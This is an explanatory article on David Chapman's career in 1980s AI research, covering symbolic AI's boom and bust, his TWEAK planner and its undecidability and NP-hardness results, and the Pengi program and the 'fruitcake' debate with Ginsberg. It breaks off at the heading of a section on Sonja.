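# David Chapman on why he left AI research and what AI got wrong

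## Chapman's career and the AI of the 1980s

David Chapman is a writer and former artificial intelligence (AI) researcher. He completed his PhD at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1990 and left the field at about the same time. Since then he has written at length, mostly on his own websites, about why the AI he learned there failed. Chapman and other researchers of that period assumed that people act by reasoning from facts held in their heads, and they tried to build machines to do the same. He came to think that people don't act this way and that the approach was unworkable in machines.

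Chapman has published little about his life. On the home page of *Meaningness*, his main website, he lists a first degree in mathematics, the doctorate, and some study of cognitive science, biochemistry, Old English and Ancient Greek literature. He later founded, ran and sold a biotech informatics company (roughly, software for biological data). He now writes what he calls web books, long works spread over dozens of linked pages, about meaning, technical reasoning and a rather unorthodox Buddhism.

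His thesis, *Vision, Instruction, and Action*, dates from April 1990. His supervisor was Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who later ran the laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the maker of robotic vacuum cleaners. The thesis describes Sonja, a program that plays a video game in which a warrior explores a dungeon. Sonja can play as well as a competent beginner on its own, but it can also take advice from a person. If the person suggests using a knife, Sonja checks the scene to determine what to do, because a knife in this game can either force a lock or kill a monster. When there is no door to open and a fire-breathing demon blocks the way, Sonja throws the knife at the demon. Chapman and Philip Agre, his collaborator at MIT, had worked out this way of thinking, in which an instruction gets its meaning from the situation. It was at odds with what most of the field then believed.

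### Symbolic AI and cognitivism

Most AI researchers believed in symbolic AI, the main research programme from the 1950s to the 1980s. They tried to produce intelligence by manipulating explicit symbols and logical statements. Chapman calls this approach by a common nickname, GOFAI, short for "good old-fashioned AI".

In a toy example of the method, a programmer stores a fact, `on(cup, tray)`, and a rule, `if on(x, y) and moved(y), then moved(x)`, meaning that anything on an object that moves will move too. When somebody adds the statement `moved(tray)`, the program matches the two statements to the rule's two conditions, with the cup as x and the tray as y, and derives a third, `moved(cup)`. The match depends only on the form of the symbols. If the programmer replaced "cup" with "G47" throughout, the program would derive `moved(G47)` in the same way. The rule also has exceptions, since cups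 can slide off trays, so the programmer must write those in as well, and then the exceptions to the exceptions.

The AI of the 1980s worked differently from today's chatbots. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, contrasts the two kinds of system in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, part of a series of columns on the history of AI in *Communications of the ACM*. In the older kind, people wrote the rules and coded the knowledge explicitly. A present-day system is trained on a mass of data, and its knowledge is spread across the numerical weights of a neural network, so nobody can point to a line that states a particular fact.

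While symbolic AI was a way of writing programs, cognitivism is a claim that people act by holding beliefs in the head as representations and reasoning from them. In *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, an essay of June 2018, Chapman contrasts it with behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained conduct without appeal to inner mental states. Cognitivists replied that "you have beliefs, consider hypotheticals, make plans", and reason from premises to conclusions. In *An interview with David Chapman about the offloaded brain*, an episode of Brian Marick's podcast *Oddly Influenced*, Chapman gives his stock example of such a belief, "grass is green". On the cognitivist view, you store that sentence, or something like it, as a truth that holds whatever you are doing. To act, you combine many such truths with a goal and prove logically that a certain series of actions will achieve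 the goal.

One could hold the theory about people without the method of programming, or the reverse, but in practice each supported the other. Philosophers who thought the mind was purely physical had trouble explaining how a belief could be a physical thing inside a skull and also be *about* something outside it. Computers seemed to solve this problem, because they were plainly physical objects that stored statements and drew conclusions from them. Chapman recalls that cognitive scientists were sure a working program would settle the matter beyond doubt, and that he was sure too until 1986, a date he gives in his notes to the audio monologue *Buddhism and cognitivism* (2019). The title of his paper with Agre from that year, "Abstract Reasoning as Emergent from Concrete Activity", reverses the cognitivist view that concrete activity depends on abstract reasoning.

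He had been close to the source of the orthodoxy. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (February 2024), another of the columns, Haigh counts seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. All eight of their authors held degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three had written their doctorates under Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field. Patrick Winston, who directed the MIT laboratory for many years, wrote the most widely adopted of the seven. The major textbooks of the era covered only symbolic methods. In her 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich dismissed neural networks in two sentences, on the grounds that no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had met "with any degree of success".

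### Boom and bust

By then the field had a product to sell, the expert system. It combined a set of rules that captured a specialist's knowledge with an "inference engine", a general program that applied the rules to a case. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed the specialist, wrote candidate rules, ran them on test cases and went back to ask about the mistakes. Mycin, from Stanford, diagnosed blood infections. The commercial showpiece was XCON, which turned customers' orders for the minicomputers of the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) into specifications for the factory. Its first release had 480 rules. Haigh reports that, by DEC's own estimate, XCON and a companion program together saved over $40 million a year.

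Investment in expert systems was around $1 billion in 1985, according to Ted Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026), which compares the AI boom of the 1980s with the present one. Two firms that came out of MIT sold expensive workstations built to run Lisp, the language used in most AI research. Governments also spent money on AI, largely out of fear of Japan, which had announced a national project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Strategic Computing Initiative, with a self-driving vehicle as one of its test cases.

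Some insiders were uneasy early. At the field's main American conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI" and described a worst case for the next five years: the vehicles fail to roll, every startup goes under, funding dries up, and everybody hurriedly renames their research projects. McDermott said some people were calling this the "AI Winter". Haigh judges that by the end of the decade it was happening just as described. DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. Few other companies could afford that for software they had bought to reduce their need for experts. Haigh adds in *Between the Booms* (November 2024) that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from a peak in 1986 and reached its lowest point only around 1999. The Turing Award, the highest honour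 in computer science, was not given for work in AI in any of the sixteen years from 1995 to 2010.

Chapman covers these events in one sentence of the 2018 essay, saying that the symbolic research programme "collapsed around 1990". The historians roughly agree with his date. Senator places the AI winter between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s, and Haigh says it started in the late 1980s and lasted two decades.

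They disagree about the cause. Chapman hardly mentions the market, and in his account the programme failed because its theories were false. For decades researchers had failed to test their ideas about knowledge, reasoning, perception and action, and when they finally did, nearly everything they had believed turned out to be wrong. The obstacles came to look like problems of principle that more effort would not solve.

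Haigh attributes the decline mainly to the market. Companies struggled to build the in-house skills that expert systems required, and a shortage of specialists had driven up wages. DARPA faced Reagan-era budget cuts as well as disappointing projects, and its leaders turned to high-performance numerical computing. Senator adds that ordinary Unix workstations, which had a much larger customer base, overtook the specialized Lisp machines, and that buyers wanted finished products for their own line of business, while AI firms offered empty "shells" that buyers had to fill with rules. A sound technology can fail commercially in all these ways, so these failures don't show that AI was mistaken about the nature of mind.

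There were also technical causes, and on these the two accounts are closer. Senator writes that expert systems were brittle: their answers became unreliable at or beyond the edge of what their rules covered. They had no common sense, could not learn, and coped badly with incomplete or uncertain information. Haigh remembers that the standard search techniques taught in AI courses in the early 1990s "would collapse if used in earnest" on problems of realistic size. Chapman would recognise all of these complaints, and would say that they all come from trying to describe the world in exact statements. The historians don't go that far, and only list them as things the software couldn't do.

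So the bust is weaker evidence for Chapman's case than its timing suggests. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which came to market at about the same time. Both came out of university and industrial laboratories and were based on bold ideas whose practicality people disputed. Relational databases became universal and made Oracle one of the world's most successful businesses, but nobody takes that as proof of a theory of human memory. By the same reasoning, neither the millions XCON saved DEC nor the burden of maintaining it shows whether people think by following rules. If symbolic AI was wrong in principle, the proof has to come from the technical work. Chapman contributed a mathematical result about planning, published in the middle of the boom.

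"Collapsed" also needs some qualifying. It fits the expert-systems industry well, but universities changed more slowly. Haigh has seen no evidence that AI courses vanished or that established professors left in large numbers. In 1991 the main American computing societies issued a model curriculum that made AI and robotics one of ten subjects for every computer science student, and Haigh, a student at Manchester in those years, still learned mostly symbolic methods. Rule-based software also remained in use under names like "business logic". But people did lose confidence in the dominant approaches, and several rivals began to replace them. One was Brooks's work on insect-like robots, which was close in spirit to what Chapman and Agre had been doing. Probabilistic methods became more influential. Judea Pearl's book on reasoning under uncertainty appeared in 1988, statistical methods had taken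 over the computer processing of language by about 1992, and the textbook that became standard after 1995 gave them special attention. Chapman was right that the old programme was finished, but the field mostly did not go in the direction he had wanted.

### Where Chapman tells the story

He has never set the whole account down in one place. It lies scattered over the following texts, in rough order of date.

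- *Vision, Instruction, and Action* (April 1990), the thesis. Besides describing Sonja, Chapman sets out the approach behind it and discusses how anyone should judge a piece of AI research.
- *Robots That Dance*, an informal research proposal that he wrote "sometime around 1990", just before he left. It circulated electronically among researchers, and he posted it on *Meaningness* in May 2016 with a new introduction and notes.
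- *The Limits of Formal Learning, or Why Robots Can't Dance* (September 2016), an interview with Uri Bram for the magazine *Nautilus*, on why the dominant approach of the 1980s failed and why his own next step was not yet feasible.
- *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* (June 2018), on the six disciplines from which AI borrows its standards, with the fullest statement of what he thinks went wrong.
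- *Buddhism and cognitivism* (2019), nineteen minutes of talk about the thinkers behind the revolt against cognitivism, including those who influenced him and Agre.
- *In the Cells of the Eggplant*, a web book on how to use formal methods well. By mid-2020 he had finished two of its five parts. Part One is his case against rationalism, his name for any belief system that exaggerates what formal methods can do, and Part Two concerns the way people manage everyday tasks such as making breakfast.
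- *Better without AI* (2023), a book against present-day AI, which he considers harmful and risky. He thinks people can probably have its hypothetical benefits without it.
- The undated interview with Marick, mainly on how the game-playing program that he and Agre wrote actually worked.

Chapman also wrote an essay about how he became a character in Ken Wilber's philosophical novel *Boomeritis* (2002), whose hero studies AI at MIT. He calls the essay the closest thing he has written to an autobiography.

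Only the first two texts date from the time they describe. The rest are recollections, most of them from a quarter-century or more later, and Chapman acknowledges that his memory has gaps and errors. When he reread the dancing-robot proposal in 2016, he had "zero memory" of a fellow roboticist's work that he had cited in it as relevant. The notes to the 2019 monologue correct several things he misremembered while recording it, including the date of a book and the profession of one of its authors.

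Much of Chapman's view was already on paper in 1990, so it isn't all hindsight. In a footnote to the 2018 essay, he points out that its framework for judging AI repeats two sections of his thesis. He adds that his main change of mind since then is to give more weight to whether a theory is scientifically true, the standard he uses in the essay to condemn symbolic AI. He may well have thought the theories false in 1990 too, but by his own account he made their falsehood his main criticism only later.

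## Planning programs and the failure of symbolic AI

Chapman's main example of a failed idea is planning, which in AI means working out a sequence of actions that provably reaches a goal, and then carrying it out. Planning programs implemented the cognitivist theory of action. Chapman wrote one himself, and the theorems he proved about it are the most rigorous evidence in his account.

Suppose the task is to make a bowl of cereal with milk and leave the kitchen tidy. A programmer gives the planner a description of the kitchen, this goal and a list of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen, and effects, which are true afterwards.

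| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pour cereal | none | cereal in bowl |
| Take out milk | milk in fridge | milk on table, milk not in fridge |
| Pour milk | milk on table, cereal in bowl | milk in bowl |
| Put away milk | milk on table | milk in fridge, milk not on table |

The goal is to have cereal in the bowl, milk in the bowl and milk in the fridge. The milk starts in the fridge, but the planner can't leave it there, because nobody can pour it without first taking it out. Four actions have 24 possible orders, and only two of them work here. Ten actions have 3,628,800 orders, and twenty have more than two quintillion. A real planner must also choose which actions to include, and how many times.

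The two working orders differ only in whether the cereal or the milk comes out first, which doesn't matter. Earl Sacerdoti's planner NOAH (1975) took advantage of this by leaving the order of two steps open until something forced a choice. A partly ordered plan like this represents all the complete orders that fit it. Chapman calls these orders the plan's completions.

### TWEAK

*Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (Chapman, 1985) is about planning for several goals that must all hold at the end, like the three in the kitchen. It is a revision of Chapman's master's thesis, and a journal published the paper in 1987. Chapman admits in it that he began with "no interest in the matter". He wanted a planner as one component of a learning system, and decided to copy NOAH exactly. After reading Sacerdoti four times and making three misconceived attempts, he had a program that worked, "but no idea why".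 So he simplified the method until he could prove theorems about it, and called the result TWEAK.

At the centre of TWEAK is a test for whether a statement must be true at a given point in a partly ordered plan, whichever completion somebody carries out. Going through the completions one by one is hopeless, since their number grows exponentially with the size of the plan. Chapman's shortcut is the "modal truth criterion". A statement *p* is necessarily true at a point *s* if and only if two conditions hold:

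- At *s* itself, or at some point that comes before *s* in every completion, the initial description or a step's effects make *p* true. Chapman calls this point the establisher.
- For every step that might come before *s* and might make *p* false (a "clobberer"), there is a step that certainly falls between it and *s* and makes *p* true again whenever the clobberer would have made it false (a "white knight").

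In the kitchen, the milk must be on the table when it is time to pour it. Taking the milk out establishes this. If the plan doesn't specify when to put the milk away, that step might come between taking it out and pouring it, which makes it a clobberer. TWEAK can repair the plan by adding the constraint that putting the milk away comes after pouring it.

For a plan of *n* steps, the test has to examine roughly *n*³ combinations of establisher, clobberer and white knight. A ten-step plan has about a thousand of these combinations, compared with 3.6 million possible orders of its steps. TWEAK also uses the test in reverse to find possible changes to the plan, each of which is a way to make a statement necessarily true.

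The standard exercise was a three-block puzzle called the Sussman anomaly. Block C sits on block A, B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If you start by putting B on C, A is stuck at the bottom. If you clear A and put it on B, then B can't move. TWEAK starts with two unordered steps, "put A on B" and "put B on C". B has to be clear before it can move, and putting A on B would cover it, so TWEAK schedules "put A on B" second. A also has to be clear, so TWEAK adds a step that moves C to the table. One more ordering constraint puts that step first, which completes the plan.

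Chapman proved that any plan TWEAK produces solves the problem, and that if TWEAK reports failure or runs forever, no solution exists. He also argued that all the earlier general-purpose planners for conjunctive goals had used the same underlying method, though most of their designers hadn't noticed. If he was right, any limit on TWEAK applied to the whole line of research.

### What the theorems rule out

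A problem is undecidable if no program can give the correct yes-or-no answer for every instance of it. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Chapman showed that planning is undecidable by encoding a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, as a planning problem. Named objects represent the squares of the machine's tape, actions represent the machine's rules, and the goal is for the machine to reach its halting state. A successful plan is a record of the machine's run, so a plan exists exactly when the machine halts.

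Chapman says this theorem is "weaker than it may appear". The proof uses an infinite initial situation, because the tape is infinite, whereas a real kitchen is finite. It also shows only that the shortest plan may be arbitrarily long. Finding that plan takes no trial and error, since the machine has only one possible action at each step. A second theorem needs only a finite initial situation, but it requires actions whose results are calculated from the current state, such as adding one to a counter.

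The result that mattered more for AI concerns what an action can do. TWEAK's actions have fixed effects, and the programmer must list every one. TWEAK therefore can't represent a tray that carries a cup along with it, because the cup's movement is an indirect effect. An ordinary symbolic program can handle this with a two-line rule. TWEAK also can't represent a block with room for two others on top. If three unordered steps each put a block there, any two of them together use up the space the third needs, though neither does alone. A test that looks at one clobberer at a time misses this conflict. Chapman called TWEAK "almost useless as a real-world planner" because of these limits on actions.

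He then proved that if an action's effects can depend on the circumstances, the test for necessary truth is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class. In the worst cases, the running time of every known method for solving such problems grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger.

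The proof turns a logical formula built from true-or-false variables into a plan. For each variable, the plan has a step that makes it true, and that step can come before or after a checkpoint. Every ordering then corresponds to one assignment of true and false, and thirty variables give over a billion assignments. At the checkpoint, conditional steps set a flag if the formula holds. A further device sets the flag anyway if a variable changes during the check. The flag is certain to be set at the end only if the formula holds under every assignment, and determining whether it does is a known hard problem.

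So the theorems rule out a planner that always halts with the right answer on every problem expressible in TWEAK's language. Unless P = NP, they also rule out a fast, exact and general test of what must be true in a partly ordered plan whose actions have conditional effects. They still allow a planner that is fast on the cases people care about, one that is sometimes wrong, or one built for a single domain. Chapman listed these three "ways out". He doubted the first would work, but called it an empirical question. He favoured a version of the third, with special tests for patterns that recur in many domains, such as a resource that some actions use up and others replenish. He thought a few dozen such tests might cover most interesting cases.

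In 1985 Chapman was still proposing better planners. But on the last page of the main text, he wonders about the "psychological reality" of this kind of planning and cites anecdotal evidence that people do something easy and fix it when it fails.

Later versions of the story make stronger claims. The introduction to the Nautilus interview credits Chapman with a mathematical proof that no feasible, general method could let AIs plan for all contingencies. In the interview, he says it became apparent in the mid-1980s that acting by making a rational plan and then executing it is "usually impossible, for technical reasons". But a theorem about worst cases doesn't show what usually happens, so he needs measurements or a different argument to support "usually".

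### Later planners

The most thorough technical reply came nine years after the journal version, in Kambhampati and Nau's *On the nature and role of modal truth criteria in planning* (1996). They accept that the test is hard when effects are conditional, but point out that a planner doesn't have to compute it. TWEAK uses the test to decide when to stop, which goal to work on next and how to achieve it. But the user only wants one sequence of actions that works, so a planner can pick a completion of its current plan at random, simulate it, and stop if it reaches the goal. This is quick even with conditional effects. UCPOP, a popular planner of the early 1990s, handled such effects with only polynomial work in each round of its search.

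They also found a mistake in Chapman's matching criterion for what is *possibly* true, which he got by swapping "necessary" and "possible" throughout. The swap fails because some completions of a plan can't be carried out, because they reach a step whose preconditions are false. Deciding possible truth is NP-hard even for TWEAK's simple actions.

Kambhampati and Nau complain that people, including Chapman, had taken his theorem as a sign that partly ordered planning could not handle more realistic actions. In their view, this belief slowed the work he had called the field's foremost challenge. They don't claim that planning is fast, though, because a planner's running time is the time per round multiplied by the number of rounds, and keeping each round short doesn't stop the number of rounds from exploding.

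Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995) showed in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning* that planning is decidable if the language has finitely many names for things and no way of constructing new ones. Chapman had left open whether planning is decidable when the initial situation is finite but the supply of names is unlimited. They showed that it is undecidable if actions can make statements false or require them to be false, and decidable otherwise.

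Among the decidable cases, the difficulty of planning depends on what the language allows. In the hardest case, planning is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If the statements have no variables, like those in the kitchen table, planning is PSPACE-complete, so memory grows only polynomially but the running time may still grow exponentially. If the set of actions is also fixed in advance, the time and memory required in theory stop growing with the size of the problem. Conditional effects don't change any of these results.

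These results show that Chapman was wrong to blame conditional effects for the difficulty of finding a plan, but also that general planning is at least as hard as he feared even without them. The results are most encouraging for planners with a fixed set of actions, an approach that resembles his own third way out. Practical success was similarly limited a decade later. Pollock (1998), in *Reasoning Defeasibly about Plans*, wrote that practical applications had come only in "narrowly circumscribed domains" where the goals were fixed and people could supply all the relevant information in advance.

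Today's language models take the second option and give up the guarantee. If you ask one how to make breakfast, it produces steps based on patterns learned from its training data, but the method doesn't prove that they will work. The theorems about exact tests don't apply to these models. Chapman allowed for something like this in 2016, when he told Nautilus that deep learning was more flexible than the older approach because its models are "statistical and implicit, rather than absolute and logical".

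### Nebulosity and premature formalization

Chapman's other argument against planning concerns the accuracy of the planner's model of the world, not computing time. The model must be exact enough for every statement in it to be true or false. He told Nautilus that nobody can make an entirely accurate one, and gave the example of a spoonful of blueberry jam. The jam has no particular shape and is sticky, squishy and somewhat runny, and the half-squashed berries don't behave like the liquid around them. Its atoms obey the laws of physics, but nobody can make breakfast by calculating what each atom will do.

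Chapman calls this nebulosity, the vagueness and variability of real things. In Meaningness' *Rationalism's responses to trouble*, a chapter of *In the Cells of the Eggplant*, he distinguishes it from vague language, which can be made more precise, and from ignorance, which more evidence can sometimes fix. Nebulosity is in the things themselves. There is no exact moment when a rotting eggplant stops being an eggplant, so no measurement could find one. Whether there is water in the refrigerator depends on whether you are thirsty or worried about damp getting into a laboratory sample. Likewise, if the carton holds one last spoonful, the planner's statement "milk in fridge" is true for somebody making coffee and false for somebody making cereal.

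The theorems don't support this argument. They are about blocks and logical formulas, and would hold even if every object were perfectly well defined. A computer of unlimited speed would still have to be told what counts as milk in the fridge. Chapman also separates nebulosity from computational complexity, which a note in the same chapter lists as another obstacle that the book doesn't discuss. Evidence that nebulosity makes planning fail would have to come from attempts to plan in messy places.

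A third criticism seems to me the most useful of the lot, because it explains why researchers made the problem so hard for themselves.

In the 2018 essay on Meaningness, Chapman describes a habit he calls premature formalization, in which researchers replace a messy real problem with a tidy mathematical one, give it the same name and forget the difference. Sometimes the tidy problem is easier than the real one, and people overestimate their progress. With planning, he thinks it was harder, because the formal version left out the actor's continuing view of the scene. TWEAK's central test, for example, is an elaborate way of deducing, before anyone enters the kitchen, whether the milk will be on the table at a certain moment, which a person about to pour can check by looking. Chapman and Agre based their game-playing program Pengi on looking instead.

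Looking has limits, because someone shopping on Saturday has to decide whether to buy milk for Sunday before there is anything on the breakfast table to look at. The planning systems also took more account of what happened during execution than the 2018 essay suggests. Chapman's 1985 survey describes systems, including NOAH's, that called the planner again when execution failed. He thought this was inadequate for a world that "has tigers in it", where one has to prepare for some contingencies in advance, which is an argument for more planning.

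### "Knowledge" and the case against rationalism

Researchers showed the same carelessness with names when they described their programs. In the 2018 essay Chapman recalls that a typical program built a labelled graph, a set of points joined by lines with words attached, and that "we called that 'knowledge'". Other algorithms were supposed to be "learning" or "reasoning". He doesn't think there is a final fact about whether such words apply, but he thinks somebody has to argue for them, and mostly nobody did. He was more careful in a brief remark in his 1985 paper, where he says the labels inside the boxes of his plan diagrams "are only mnemonic". They help the reader, but TWEAK would work the same without them.

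A label does not by itself connect to the thing it names. In *Reference*, Chapman asks how the formula "Samoyed(Samantha)" could be about one particular dog, and answers that people connect the two, for instance by hanging a name tag on her collar. In a planner, the programmer makes this connection, though the program is credited with it.

Chapman blames philosophy for how long researchers took to notice that symbolic AI was failing. They were already sure of cognitivism, and they wrote programs to prove it. The usual "experiment" was to run the program on three small inputs and get the desired outputs. A test would have needed a hypothesis that could fail. This complaint is fair, but it also applies to his best-known result, a set of mathematical theorems that don't test any claim about how people do everyday tasks such as making breakfast.

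In the *Eggplant*, he extends the diagnosis from AI to rationalism in general, by which he means an exaggerated faith in formal methods, usually with a promise of guaranteed correctness. In *Rationality, rationalism, and alternatives*, on Meaningness, he assesses seven claims. He agrees with the first two, that it is better to be rational than irrational and that systematic methods often work and should be used where they fit. He rejects the strong ones, which range from "rationality is all you need" to the claim that a single master method gives an optimal result. He recommends meta-rationality, which means judging informally which formal method, if any, suits a situation and how to apply it.

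In Meaningness' *Acting on the truth*, Chapman discusses planning alongside game theory, decision theory and control theory. All four, he says, derive the best action from true beliefs, using mathematics that is simple in concept but far too slow to compute in full. Programmers therefore use heuristics, rules that consider only a few of the possibilities. These sometimes work well, but there is no analysis of when. Any guarantee, such as TWEAK's correctness proof, covers only a "closed world", in which nothing matters except what the model includes.

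He adds that much of what people do depends on know-how. To turn a bicycle left, you first turn the wheel briefly to the right. Every cyclist does this, though many would deny it. Their false belief doesn't stop them from riding, and a physicist who had all the right beliefs but had never ridden would still fall off.

Chapman grants that planning is "effective and essential" in aircraft manufacturing, where engineers make the parts behave reliably and keep outside disturbances away. This fits the record of planners in narrow domains, but it also makes his thesis hard to refute, because he can attribute any planner's failure to nebulosity and any success to engineering that removed it. The thesis would be testable if he said in advance how messy a setting can be before planning stops being useful, but he gives no such measure.

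Some readers doubt that Chapman and the rationalists disagree about much. Kenny (2019) linked to Chapman's chapter *Doing being rational* on LessWrong, a forum whose members mostly count themselves as rationalists in a looser sense, and reported that many of them objected to separating meta-rationality from rationality. If choosing the right method is part of reasoning well, a sensible rationalist already does what Chapman recommends, and few people hold the doctrine he attacks. Kenny still held the objection "at least terminologically", but saw less and less real disagreement, even about probabilistic reasoning.

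Chapman comes closest to answering this in *Part One* of Meaningness, where he writes that most technical professionals accept rationalism "without much thought", having absorbed it in school science classes. He offers no survey to back this up. He regards the logical positivism of the early twentieth century as the last serious version of the doctrine, so by his own account he is arguing mainly with a habit of mind. He has better grounds for attributing rationalism to the AI researchers of the 1980s, since he was one of them and had shared their conviction.

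## Pengi, the dancing robot and the decision to leave

Chapman gave up on planning at about the time he was writing up his theorems on it. In later notes he dates the change to 1986, but in two accounts from nearer the time he puts it a year earlier. In the thesis, he says that Agre, Brooks, Leslie Kaelbling and Stanley Rosenschein reached the same conclusion around 1985. He gives the same year in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989), a magazine article defending the program that he and Agre built instead.

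Much of the impetus came from Agre. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) recalls that he wanted real-life examples of planning, so he began writing down small episodes from his day, such as washing the dishes, in as much detail as he could remember. He and Chapman made this into a method. Agre would invent a name for something that kept happening, and would then start noticing it everywhere. One such name was "hassle", meaning a small recurring trouble like cutlery slipping into the waste disposal. After a couple of years, his picture of everyday life was very different from what AI had taught him, and almost impossible to explain to anyone. Chapman was one of the few friends who listened to his attempts.

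Agre looked for a vocabulary among people who claimed to know what was wrong with AI. One was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose *What Computers Can't Do* drew on Martin Heidegger's analysis of everyday skills. In this analysis, people making breakfast normally use bowls and spoons without reasoning about them, and people can reason formally only because they already have such practical skills. Chapman told Nautilus that cognitive science "had it exactly backward", and that Dreyfus had foreseen the impasse over planning more than a decade earlier. In their 1986 paper, now on Meaningness, Chapman and Agre suggest that children come to abstract thought late because it grows out of and depends on simple practical activity.

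The other main source was ethnomethodology, the close study of how people get everyday things done. Its practitioners went through audio and video recordings moment by moment, without guessing at what was in anyone's head. Chapman gave Marick an example from his own kitchen. A graduate student's bowls don't match, and the good ones end up at the top of the stack because you take a decent bowl from near the top, wash it, and put it back on top. After a party the order is lost, but it returns over some weeks without anyone intending it or thinking of it.

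Chapman calls the resulting view interactionism, because it explains activity by the continuing exchange between a person and their surroundings. Agre argues in his doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (Agre, 1988), that people decide afresh at each moment what to do. This works, he says, because life is mostly routine and the world is "fundamentally benign". He accepts that people use plans, but only as one resource among several. Chapman adds that people often react to a new event within a fraction of a second, which is too little time for the brain to prove a theorem.

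### How Pengi plays

Agre was despairing over an overambitious program of his own when Chapman "saved my life by writing Pengi", as Agre puts it in the acknowledgements. Pengi plays Pengo, a video game that Chapman reconstructed from memory, not very accurately. The game was an odd test for a theory of a benign world, since the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees hunt it. A bee kills the penguin by reaching it or by kicking a block into it, and the penguin can kick blocks at the bees. The bees turn at random, which spoils any long plan.

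Pengi controls the penguin and sees the whole board, as a human player would. It has two parts. The visual system, modelled on what psychologists then knew about human attention, has a small set of markers that it can place on objects and keep on them as they move. It outputs simple facts about the marked objects, such as whether one is closer than another. The central system is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates with no memory. At every tick of the game's clock, the gates turn true-or-false values from the visual system into a direction to move and a decision whether to kick.

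Suppose a block is in a straight line between the penguin and a bee. The penguin and the bee move at the same speed, so whichever is nearer the block will get there first and can kick it at the other. The visual system marks the bee and the block and compares the distances. If the bee is nearer, the gates move the penguin out of the line of fire. If the penguin is nearer, they send it towards the block and then make it kick. Pengi does this without a plan. If the bee wanders off halfway through, the visual system stops detecting the line-up, so the gates stop sending the penguin towards the block.

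The markers give Pengi what Agre and Chapman called deictic representation, which picks out a thing by its present relation to the actor and the actor's purpose ("the bee attacking me") rather than by a fixed identity ("bee 12"). Bee 12 may be the bee to run from at one moment and the bee to kill at the next, but Pengi doesn't represent the fact that it is the same bee. A conventional program has to match a rule about "any bee and any block" against numbered individuals, and ten bees and a hundred blocks make a thousand pairs. Spector explains to his students in *Situated Activity* that deictic representation removes the variables from such rules. The visual system still has to search for the bee that matters.

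Spector also shows how a sequence of actions can arise without anyone writing it down. One rule makes the penguin run when something is chasing it, and another makes it kick through any wall it runs into. Together they make the penguin cross the maze by running and kicking through walls in turn, though neither rule specifies repetition. Pengi sets traps in a similar way. It kicks a block into line with a bee, chases the block, and kicks again, because each new arrangement of pieces triggers the next move.

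Agre and Chapman (1987) say that Pengi's activity is "apparently planful" although the program has no explicit model of the world. That is fair if "model" means a database of facts. But Pengi's markers keep track of which bee is which from one tick to the next, which is why Chapman objected when people called the program "reactive".

Decades later, Chapman told Marick that Pengi was "superhumanly good in some ways, and terrible in others". It could track more moving objects than a person can, which made it unrealistic, but it played much worse than a reasonably competent human. He and Agre had given it only a few situations to recognize and meant to add many more. They never did, for reasons he "can't fully remember". He thinks the main ones were that Agre had to finish his PhD and that Chapman wanted to take the research in a different direction.

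### The fruitcake argument

In *Universal Planning* (1989), Matthew Ginsberg argued that programs of this general kind could never handle problems of an interesting size. He defined a universal plan as a function that gives an immediate action for every possible situation, and asked how large a circuit has to be to contain one. With *n* independent on-off sensors there are 2ⁿ situations, so if the only choice is whether to act, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible plans.

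Ginsberg then counted circuits. Each two-input gate is one of 16 types, and each input comes from a sensor or another gate, so *g* gates give at most 16ᵍ × (*g* + *n*)²ᵍ⁺¹ circuits. There are fewer circuits than plans unless *g* grows roughly as fast as 2ⁿ. A typical plan needs about 20 million gates for thirty sensors and about 15 billion for forty, by this formula.

He was gentler with Pengi. He called it an approximate universal plan, one that sometimes does the wrong thing, and thought this "entirely reasonable" for a video game. He worried about tasks that need thought. Suppose you are stacking two blocks, and each time you fetch the second, a baby moves the first. You might carry both blocks at once, or shut the baby in the bathroom. A program with all its responses fixed in advance would need those solutions built in. His own example of a hard task was stacking nine lettered blocks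 to spell "fruitcake", with more than 362,880 possible starting arrangements.

Chapman replied that the counting argument would also show that vision is impossible, since a picture has many pixels. The argument applies to arbitrary functions, but real tasks have regularities that a designer can exploit. Pengi also keeps some memory in its markers, and a small amount of memory can reduce an exponentially large circuit for vision to one whose size is proportional to the number of pixels.

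He then wrote a program called Blockhead in one day and had it copy a stack spelling "fruitcake" in a world of 45 blocks, which allows about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. Blockhead puts a marker on the bottom block of the model stack and reads its letter. It finds another block with that letter, moves anything on top of it to the table, adds the block to the new stack, and moves the marker up one block. It doesn't use the identity of the blocks it clears away or the positions of the other blocks, so it doesn't distinguish between most of the 10⁵⁶ arrangements. Its central system has 152 gates.

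Chapman was right about the mathematics. Ginsberg had partly conceded the point by allowing that a plan might be compact if its sensors reported the right things, but he complained that an earlier solution to the fruitcake problem relied on sensors designed specially for it. Blockhead's visual operations are more general, apart from reading letters, and Chapman noted that colours would work as well as letters. The remaining objection is that somebody has to find the regularities. In his reply, Chapman calls this "most of the work" of designing such a system, and he had done it himself for both his programs. He also listed what he considered the best criticisms of Pengi: it works in only one domain, it doesn't improve with practice, and some kinds of new situation leave it helpless. A program that learned skills might overcome all three limitations.

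### Sonja and a failed attempt at learning

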